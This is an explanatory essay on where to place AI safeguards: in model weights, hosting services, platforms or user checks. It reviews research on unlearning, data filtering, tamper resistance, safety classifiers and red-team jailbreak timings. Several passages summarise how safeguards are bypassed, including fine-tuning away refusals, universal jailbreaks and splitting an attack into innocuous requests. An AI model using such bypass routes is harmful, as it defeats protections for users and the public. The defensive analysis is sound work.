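# Where to place safeguards on AI: the model's weights, the service, the platform or the user

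## What a control point is and the four places to put one

Safeguards on artificial intelligence are measures that keep people from using an AI system to do harm or keep the system from harming its users. Someone has to operate each safeguard at a particular place. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for malware. The company that hosts the model can filter what users send and what the model returns. An app store can reject an app built on the model, and a chatbot's operator can require proof of age at sign-up. These actors can see and change different things, so a rule that works well in one place may do nothing in another.

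A control point is a place between a model's training and its use where someone can permit, change or block what happens. The idea comes from research on the internet. Clark (2012), in *Control point analysis*, observed that governments act on the internet through the people and companies who run it, using tools such as law, procurement, research funding and a seat in standards bodies. Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, therefore asked who can directly control how the internet works, what options those actors really have, and how others can influence them.

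Choucri (2015), in the final report of an MIT and Harvard project on which Clark worked, describes applying the method by tracing a user's request, such as creating or retrieving a web page, and noting who takes part at each step and what they can do. Fetching a page involves at least the maker of the browser, the internet provider, whoever translates the site's name into a numerical address, and the host of the page. Any of them can stop the request, and each sees a different part of it. The project compared control points in China and the United States, then did the same for Google. Control points also change. Ortiz Freuler (2025), in *Infrastructural power*, lists ways states deal with a control point they dislike, including building a route around it, breaking up the company that holds it, and hijacking it.

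### From training to the user

An AI model can be traced the same way, starting with training, when the developer has the most freedom and the least information about what people will do with the result. A training program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. The developer can inspect the data, leave documents out, test the model, train it to refuse certain requests, or decide not to release it. The weights are the earliest of the four places for a safeguard. Because the model has no users yet, a developer who puts one there has to decide in advance how the model will treat everyone who ever writes to it.

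Next the developer chooses a form of release. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that a company controls, and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. A company can also open a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework, let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the weights last.

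The hosting service is another place to put a safeguard. The host can run a deployment layer around the model, made up of filters, monitors and account rules, and it sees requests, answers and the history of each account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit how many requests an account may send, look for unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. The holder of that copy can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, to adapt it to a language or profession or to remove refusals. Flaws in downloaded copies are also harder to repair. Tse and colleagues observe that a host can roll out a fix to every user at once, while a fix for an open model works only if those who built on it choose to install it.

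An open-weight model can still run behind a service with good filters. The filters then cover only the people who use that service.

Platforms are the businesses between the service and the user that carry AI to the public: app stores, operating systems, websites that host models for download, search engines, social networks and payment firms. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) describe them in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which followed a workshop with the software platform GitHub. They complain that policy attention goes mostly to the model's original developer and overlooks the firms that help people find models and put them to use. A platform typically sees a product's description, an uploaded file or a payment, and seldom the conversation. It can delist, demote or label a product, or refuse payment. For example, Hugging Face and GitHub can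 write terms of service that let them remove models someone has modified for harmful purposes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

These places are roles, and one company may fill several. Srikumar and colleagues note that a model host that also lets visitors run models on its own machines can monitor use much as an app developer can. A large AI company may train the model, host it and sell the app, which gives it three control points. With open models, the same roles are spread across many firms, and it may be that none of them takes responsibility.

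The last place is the user. A service or platform usually runs the check, but the check concerns the person, whatever they ask for. Age assurance is any method of establishing age, whether from a document, an estimate based on a face or email address, or behaviour. Identity verification establishes which person or organisation is behind an account. Trusted access builds on it by giving vetted users capabilities that the service withholds from everyone else. All of these measures require someone to control access to the model. Tse and colleagues stress that an open-weight release reaches every kind of actor at once, from casual users to well-funded teams, with no way to admit some and exclude others.

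### Why the duty falls on a third party

A safeguard at any of these places usually requires work from someone other than the wrongdoer. The standard argument for this comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), which examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Its model gatekeepers were accountants and lawyers. For example, an auditor who refuses to sign false accounts can stop a fraud that the police might discover years later, if at all.

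Kraakman thought gatekeeping was a good idea only under four conditions, which Zittrain (2006) sets out in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. Second, private parties must have too little reason of their own to step in. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Fourth, the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the harm gatekeeping does to innocent third parties, for instance by damaging a firm's relations with its honest customers.

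Gatekeepers also differ in how much they do. In Kraakman's terms, a whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone watches over a client through a long relationship. A payment firm that drops a merchant acts as a bouncer, while a hosting service that follows whole conversations comes closer to a chaperone. The chaperone's role requires much more judgement and, for a hosting service, much more access to what people write.

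Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, says part of the appeal is that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. But Laidlaw objects that this tradition treats the people passing through the gate only as possible wrongdoers, and argues that an account of the gatekeeper's duties should start from those people's rights, including free expression and privacy. *The New Gatekeepers* describes laws that make firms police other businesses as a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that badly designed ones also create an "expansive area of unaccountable authority".

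In *Regulating Information Flows*, Farrell (2006) ties a state's use of private firms as proxy regulators to whether a "point of control" exists. Zittrain saw peer-to-peer file sharing remove one such point, the central websites that a court could order to shut down. He expected the pressure to move to software developers, who might have to write programs that they could recall or modify after users had them. Open weights put AI developers in much the same position, except that nobody can recall the weights, so developers can rely only on what they did before release.

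### Four tests for a control point

Clark's question about influence suggests testing any control point for enforceability, meaning whether a government, or anyone else, can make the actor comply. A company with an office and a bank account in the country is easy to reach, but the anonymous uploader of a modified model is not, even though the uploader may have as much direct control over the file as the company has over its servers.

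Kraakman's phrase about market alternatives points to circumvention, which has two forms that call for different remedies. Bypass means defeating a control that stays in place. A common tool is a VPN, or virtual private network, which sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so that someone in a country that requires age checks can appear to be in one that does not. Jailbreaking, which includes rephrasing a request until the model answers what it should refuse, is also bypass. Displacement means leaving the controlled service for one that has no control. A stricter check may reduce bypass but increase displacement. If visits to a controlled website fall after a new rule, the fall alone does not show whether people stopped, went elsewhere, or came back under a foreign address. A related measure is coverage, the share of all relevant use that passes through the control.

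Leakage occurs when the thing a control guards escapes it, as when someone copies the weights, resells an account that has passed its checks, or trains a rival model on the guarded model's answers. This test has no close counterpart in Kraakman's original setting, because an auditor's refusal leaves nothing to copy, whereas a model is a file. Leakage and displacement often occur together, since people can switch to a leaked model, but stopping one does not undo the other.

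The remaining test is privacy, meaning what the operator of a control learns about users and what anyone who later obtains its records could learn. Most of those users will have done nothing wrong. They are Kraakman's innocent third parties, and the people whose rights Laidlaw found missing from the theory.

### A request for attack code

Srikumar and colleagues show how to trace one harm, sexual images of real people made without consent, along the whole chain. The developer screens the training data, those who adapt the model add filters, the model host removes versions built to make such images, app makers add detection and a way to report abuse, and social networks limit the spread. Two other cases can be traced the same way.

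Suppose a stranger asks a model for code that exploits a known flaw in a popular web server. A criminal would use it to break in, while a defender would use it to test whether their own company's servers are vulnerable, and both may type the same words. Such capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and the request alone does not show which is meant. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues for developing these capabilities for defense.

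In the weights, the developer can try to leave the skill out or train the model to refuse. Either choice affects criminals and defenders alike. If the weights are open, defenders can adapt the model and run it on their own machines, which Tse and colleagues count among the benefits of openness. Even unskilled criminals can do the same, because a capable team can strip the safeguards once and publish the modified model for anyone to download.

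The hosting service has more evidence. It can look at earlier messages and at whether the user seems to be targeting somebody else's network, and it can cut off the account, but it still has to guess the user's purpose. Platforms mostly see too little even to guess. A model host can remove a model that its uploader advertises for crime, but an ordinary coding model isn't advertised that way, and a payment firm sees only a subscription. Checking who the user is adds outside evidence. If the account belongs to an employee of a known security firm, a defensive purpose is more likely, and a verified name tells investigators whom to look for if that guess was wrong.

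### A 14-year-old and a companion chatbot

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to as a friend or romantic partner, often over a long period. Suppose a 14-year-old signs up for one. The model's weights don't contain the user's age. The model has the text of the conversation, but the teenager may not mention their age or may lie about it. If the developer made the model suitable for a 14-year-old in every conversation, it would restrict adults as well.

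The service can pick up hints that a user may be a child, such as talk of homework or activity that stops during school hours. It can also watch how a conversation develops, which may matter more than any single answer. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises AI risk management for looking for danger in one component at a time, usually the model or its outputs. The essay cites reports of mental and physical harm to chatbot users, and notes that long conversations can wear down safety training. A filter that judges one message at a time could miss harm that builds up over weeks.

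An app store may hold a user's birth date or a link to a parent's account, and it can block the download of a chatbot without seeing the chat. But the user can still reach the same chatbot on a website. If the service checks age at sign-up, the check applies however the user gets there.

The gatekeeper argument fits this case less neatly. The control protects the teenager, who may well be the one trying to get around it. If there is a wrongdoer, it may be the service, which earns money from the conversations and so lacks the detachment that Laidlaw describes. An app store is somewhat more detached, though it may take a share of the subscription. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse from reckless use, which is misguided or uninformed. The criminal who wants attack code is an example of deliberate misuse. A company that launches a companion app without considering children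 looks more like an example of recklessness, and product-safety rules suit it better than efforts to find bad actors.

The attack-code case depends on the user's purpose, and the companion chatbot case on the user's age. Age is the same for every message that day, and a check can in principle confirm that someone is under 18 without learning their name. Purpose can change with each request, and no document states it. The same engineer may have a good reason on Monday and a bad one on Friday, so a service that wants to judge purpose will tend to ask who the user is and what they have done before. It can limit those questions to the few people who ask for attack code, but to find the 14-year-old, it has to establish something about the age of every user, including adults.

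## Building the safeguard into the model's weights

When a safeguard is built into the weights, every user gets the same model, so nobody has to collect users' ages, names or purposes. The safeguard works on a laptop without an internet connection. It is also included when other companies host the model, even those that would never have installed their own filter, and when someone steals a copy of the weights.

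A further argument applies to open-weight models, which have few other safeguards available. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but anyone running the model can trivially switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves.

A safeguard built into a model's weights is vulnerable to tampering, which means changing the weights, usually by further training, so that the safeguard no longer works. How much tampering it survives depends largely on whether the developer taught the model not to use an ability or kept it from learning that ability.

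### Refusal training and unlearning

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Later, in refusal training, they give the model harmful requests and reward it for declining them. This training can cover almost any kind of request a developer can describe, from malware to harassment. But a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison still has whatever chemistry it learned in pretraining.

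Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains a finished model to shift its internal activity toward a fixed random pattern on text about the unwanted subject, while keeping that activity close to what it was before on other text. Afterwards the model does badly on questions about the subject, as if the knowledge were gone.

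*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of RMU, a method meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. RMU cut the model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons, from 83.2% to 44.1%, where guessing would get 25%. The researchers then trained the model on 250 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary instructions and answers, from which they had removed the life-science portions. The score rose back to 78.3%. This training hadn't retaught the model the biology, so RMU must have left most of that knowledge in the weights.

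Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training mainly brings them into a form people can use. On their account, a finished model isn't organised in a way that lets a developer remove one subject cleanly.

Refusals are about as fragile. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack. They looked for attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth, since a badly damaged model may not be much help to a criminal. They then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. For every model, at least one attack raised this rating above 0.74, including for the five versions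 of Meta's Llama 3 to which researchers had added special defences.

Claims of tamper resistance therefore call for some caution. Training updates a model's weights in small steps. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers typically break the same kinds of defence within several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

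Refusal training is still useful because it works on people who use the model as released and don't look for a jailbreak, who are probably a large majority. But it can't protect an open-weight model from someone willing to alter it, or stop others from misusing the altered copy once it circulates.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

The alternative is to remove the relevant text before pretraining, so that the capability never forms. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology relevant to biological weapons, at a larger scale than earlier open studies.

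The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of key terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the hazardous subject. Any training document containing two or more of those terms goes to the second stage, a small classifier that judges from the text whether the document is about the subject or only shares some of its vocabulary. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so it uses only an estimated 0.83% of the computation that training the model takes.

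The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered data. For these, they preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so in the main phase of training they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist caught, or 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final phase with more scientific text, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents for one model. Adding the classifier reduced that to 4.96% for another.

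The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the biothreat questions. They did no better than guessing on a version of the biothreat test that stopped them from comparing the possible answers side by side.

More importantly, the filtered models showed substantial resistance to tampering, even when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to unlearning that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, but did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models. A business that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

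The tampering runs took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't very much, and that somebody who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They hope the scarcity of good training material will hold attackers back. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. Nobody has worked out how much effort a truly dangerous dataset would require, or how well it would work. The obstacle looks serious for an amateur but much less so for a state.

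There are other reasons for caution. The models are small, and the researchers stopped training them once they passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so they perform worse than other open models of their size. A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure whether a model could help someone carry out laboratory work. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio, so the researchers used subsets that are harder to game.

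A filtered model can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt, and this limit seems the hardest to engineer away. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence held once the researchers combined supplying the abstract with further training. Many AI systems can now search the web, so they may find the missing knowledge with a single query. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model, which would then add little. That is only partly reassuring, because much of an expert's value lies in knowing what to search for and how to fit the results together. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has directly tested whether a large filtered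 model with a search engine is much worse at this than an unfiltered one.

### Finer filters and removable parts

Removing whole documents from the training data wastes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the Deep Ignorance classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The rest are harmless, but the model never learns from them. Hazardous passages can also appear in otherwise ordinary documents.

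Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their classifier marks words about the unwanted subject. Training then either leaves those words in the text without teaching the model to predict them, or replaces them with a placeholder. The researchers lacked the resources to train models big enough to be dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging if it continues, but even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

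They also tested a common objection to filtering, that a model which knows nothing about a subject can't recognise it well enough to refuse. After refusal training, models trained without medical tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't refuse notably more questions on other subjects. Models trained with document filtering did badly at this and also refused many ordinary questions.

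Any kind of filtering gives every user a model that lacks the same knowledge. A hospital or a vaccine laboratory may need that knowledge, and training a separate model for each type of customer is very expensive. Several groups have therefore tried to confine knowledge of a subject to a removable part of the model. The developer can then keep the full version for approved users and publish a version without that part.

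Shilov and colleagues reserved a small portion of a model for biology and arranged training so that text labelled as biology changed only that portion. After they deleted that portion, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed the same amount, while one treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million. Reserving the portion made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. The model had 254 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia.

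*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its models have a shared core and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Switching off a module removes the model's knowledge of that subject. One training run produces every combination of modules, so five versions of the model need a fifth of the training that five separately filtered models would. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of filtering.

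The method is also less affected by bad labels than filtering is. When the researchers labelled only half the data, the filtered models learned about as much of the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model does in 85% of its training. The modular model learned less, but still about as much as an ordinary model does in 60%. The tampering test was also mild, using about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in Deep Ignorance.

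Both methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead modified finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. They added new sub-networks and trained the model so that knowledge of hazardous biology moved into them. They then deleted those sub-networks and used RMU to clean up what remained. On Qwen3.5, the WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2% to 32.4%.

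In Jin and colleagues' headline result, the score rose to only 42.8% after another 250 million tokens of ordinary training. But they left the removable parts attached during that training, so that the parts absorbed any biology knowledge that returned, and cut them out at the end. Only the developer can do this, before release, because the stripped model that others download no longer has those parts. When Jin and colleagues gave the stripped model the same training, the score rose to 63.0%. This number is more relevant for a safeguard that has to survive publication, and it comes from training with no hostile intent. It is still better than the result for RMU alone, but it suggests that moving knowledge out of a finished model is a weaker protection than never putting it in.

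### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can study what happens when safeguards in the weights fail, as OpenAI did in August 2025 before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while keeping its general abilities. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

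On average, the altered model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In hacking, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach "High" in either area, and OpenAI published the weights.

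This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one. The test established that gpt-oss was not capable enough to be very dangerous, but its safeguards failed completely, as the researchers expected. A more capable model could fail the same test, and its developer would then have to withhold the weights or find a safeguard that holds.

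OpenAI's decision also relied partly on a comparison with other open models, which already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues warn that, with such comparisons, a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach a high level of risk without any single release looking like a big step.

The study also contains an awkward result for filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. This doesn't refute Deep Ignorance, which compared models that differed only in their data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models. A large model may also learn most of a subject from the half of a dataset that remains. But an outsider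 learns very little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data without knowing how much it removed and how the model performs after somebody has tried to put the knowledge back.

### Harms that need no rare knowledge

Filtering suits weapons biology because the important facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents, which isn't true of many other harms. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist tampering better than models trained on unfiltered data. Some earlier studies found that such filtering can make a model easier to jailbreak, possibly because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it.

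O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as insulting people or going along with a harmful request, and it requires no particular facts. The hypothesis fits the evidence so far. It would also explain why Rathi and Radford found refusals easier to teach after filtering. Their models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, but an insult consists of familiar words.

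Manipulation looks like a propensity in this sense. A companion chatbot that makes a lonely 14-year-old feel guilty for logging off is using forms of emotional pressure that are common in novels and family arguments. No developer could filter these out of the training data and still have a model worth talking to. Training the model to behave better is still worthwhile, but tampering easily removes that kind of safeguard.

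Sexual images are a harder case to classify, because a developer can filter them out of an image model's training data. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator it released in November 2022. Many users complained, in part because the new model was worse than earlier versions at drawing people. Within weeks the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter, explaining that the original filter had removed too many images of people. Users who disliked both versions could keep using the older ones they had already downloaded.

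So the filter took away something people wanted for innocent reasons, and it did nothing about the models already in circulation. The second problem affects every safeguard in the weights, because such a safeguard protects only the models that have it. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

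### Skills that defenders also lose

Filtering out attack code would probably stop a model from helping companies test their own servers, as well as from helping criminals. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. They see good evidence that filtering can limit knowledge of whole scientific fields, but much less evidence that it works for abilities as closely intertwined as offensive and defensive hacking. Roland and colleagues say, in discussing their own modules, that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate harmful and useful capabilities that overlap heavily.

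Hacking may pose a deeper problem, because a model could get better at it whatever its training data contains about exploits. When Wallace and colleagues looked at why gpt-oss failed its hacking exercises, they found mostly general failings: it managed its time badly, used its tools poorly and gave up on promising approaches too soon. If those failings are what hold a model back, a developer who makes it more patient and better with tools for ordinary programmers will also make it a better hacker.

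Cutting out a model's removable parts can also weaken its general knowledge of biology. Jin and colleagues tested Intern-S2, another open-weight model, on ten biology and health subjects in a general exam. The version with its removable parts cut out scored 68.2%, while a version that had only gone through RMU scored 85.8%. The two versions scored within about a point of each other on all other subjects. The loss therefore affects medical students and biologists, nearly all of whom have no interest in weapons.

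Keeping a full version for approved users would spare some of them and let the company in the attack-code example test its own server. But a single public copy would make the stripped version pointless, so the developer has to keep the full model on machines it controls and decide who can use it.

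## Filtering and monitoring at the service that runs the model

The case for putting safeguards at the service is that the host can respond to what users do, whereas the developer had to guess this before release. The host can change a filter without retraining the model, and it can close the accounts of people who misuse the service.

Switching on a new filter may take only hours, but making a good one takes longer. In June 2026, while a government order kept Claude Fable 5 offline, Anthropic spent about two weeks on a filter to block one reported way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

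The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, sorts safeguards into five types. Capability limitation, such as data filtering, and behavioural alignment, such as refusal training, change the weights. Detection and intervention covers the classifiers and monitors that a host runs, and what the host does when they find something. Access control governs who may use a model, which capabilities they get, and what the model may do on a computer. The last type, supporting the wider ecosystem, means giving governments and others the information and tools to defend themselves. The list describes what developers do, so it has no type for app stores or payment firms.

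### One request, step by step

If the stranger who wants attack code sends the request to a hosted model, an input classifier checks it before the model answers. A safeguard classifier is a second model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The Forum describes several ways to build one. A developer can prompt a general language model to classify text as harmful or harmless, which is easy to set up but expensive to run on every message. Training a model for the task takes longer but costs less per message. A linear probe costs even less because it only applies a simple formula to the main model's activations, the numbers that model already computes as it runs. However, developers generally have to retrain the probe for each new model.

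If the input classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse. If it answers, an output classifier checks the text as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

A service can send a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes anything related to hacking to a trained classifier. The two together determine whether to block the request. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Blocked requests were rerouted this way throughout Anthropic's hacking tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. An innocent user who triggers the filter gets a somewhat worse answer, which is easier to accept than a refusal.

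The host can also look at the account as a whole. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes searching for misuse after the fact, in addition to refusals and classifiers. The Astra model refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. The Frontier Model Forum lists further steps that a host can take as the danger grows: end the session, send the conversation to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, go to the police. A host can also warn the user or ban the account.

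Banning a user ends a pattern of abuse that blocking single messages might never stop, but the user can open another account unless something makes that difficult. Somebody can also spread a harmful task across several accounts from the start. Finding such patterns requires storing conversations, which reduces users' privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to catch abuse that runs over many requests.

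### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public evidence on filters comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model wrote sample requests and answers for each kind of content. The researchers expanded this set by translating and rewording the samples and adding known jailbreak styles, then used it to train one classifier to screen inputs and another to screen outputs. When a new threat appears, a developer can edit the list and generate new training data.

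They then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

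But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. A later version, built to block chemical weapons content, raised the share of traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It stopped over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. However, no crowd of paid attackers had tried to break this version, so it would be a mistake to quote the thousands of hours of attacks and the 0.38-point increase as results for the same filter.

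Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured refusals and resistance to attack on the same system. Attackers had learned to make a request and its answer each look harmless when read alone, so the new "exchange" classifier reads them together. To save money, a probe watches all traffic and passes only the most suspicious 5.5% to this larger classifier. The researchers ran the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. In about 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions.

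| System | Computing cost of the safeguard, relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

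The fall in cost is the clearest result. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few serious weaknesses. They found one in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and would have expected 1.75 at the exchange classifier's rate. They would have expected nearly four at the earlier design's rate, so the evidence of improvement over that design looks stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare their refusal rate, 0.05% of traffic, with the 2025 figure of 0.38%. But their rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before they added their new ideas.

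A model may still give a poor answer when an attack gets through. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreak methods to a set of difficult science questions, the model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They warn that attackers can probably find methods that reduce performance less. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

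### How long outside testers need

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested many companies' safeguards and found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report also describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives the times behind such comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* as about ten minutes for some models and seven hours for others released six months later.

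These times depend heavily on the subject. For one model, testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes to get other kinds of harmful content. Companies have evidently put most of their effort into a few catastrophic risks, so the performance of weapons filters is weak evidence of how well a service protects people from fraud or harassment. Davies attributes the improvement to effort and investment. Greater capability alone doesn't make a model much harder to jailbreak, so a regulator can't count on the next model being safer because it is smarter.

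In spring 2026, the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the safeguards against hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked.

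The safeguards held up better in tests of Fable 5.1 before its release in September. Trajectory Labs, a firm under contract to Anthropic, spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. It also didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, though, its testers split an attack into small requests that Anthropic's rules allow, and four of these sessions produced a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. That may be right, since the flaws were already public, but the tests didn't establish it.

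The 74 hours and the six hours come from different testers and tasks, so they don't show how much better one system is than the other. All such figures measure the time it takes to discover a jailbreak. Once somebody publishes one, the next person may need only a few minutes to use it, if the host hasn't yet noticed and repaired the filter.

### Why most blocked requests are innocent

Suppose a service receives a million requests, and assume that 20 of them are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of innocent ones. It blocks 19 harmful requests and about 500 innocent ones, so only 3.7% of blocked requests are harmful. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it would block about 3,800 innocent requests, and the harmful share would drop to 0.5%.

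Let *p* be the share of all requests that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of innocent requests that it blocks. The harmful share of everything it blocks is then

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When harmful requests are this rare, the result depends mostly on *f*. Catching every harmful request would add only one to the 19 caught, while halving *f* would prevent 250 innocent requests from being blocked. For half of all blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about 19 requests in a million.

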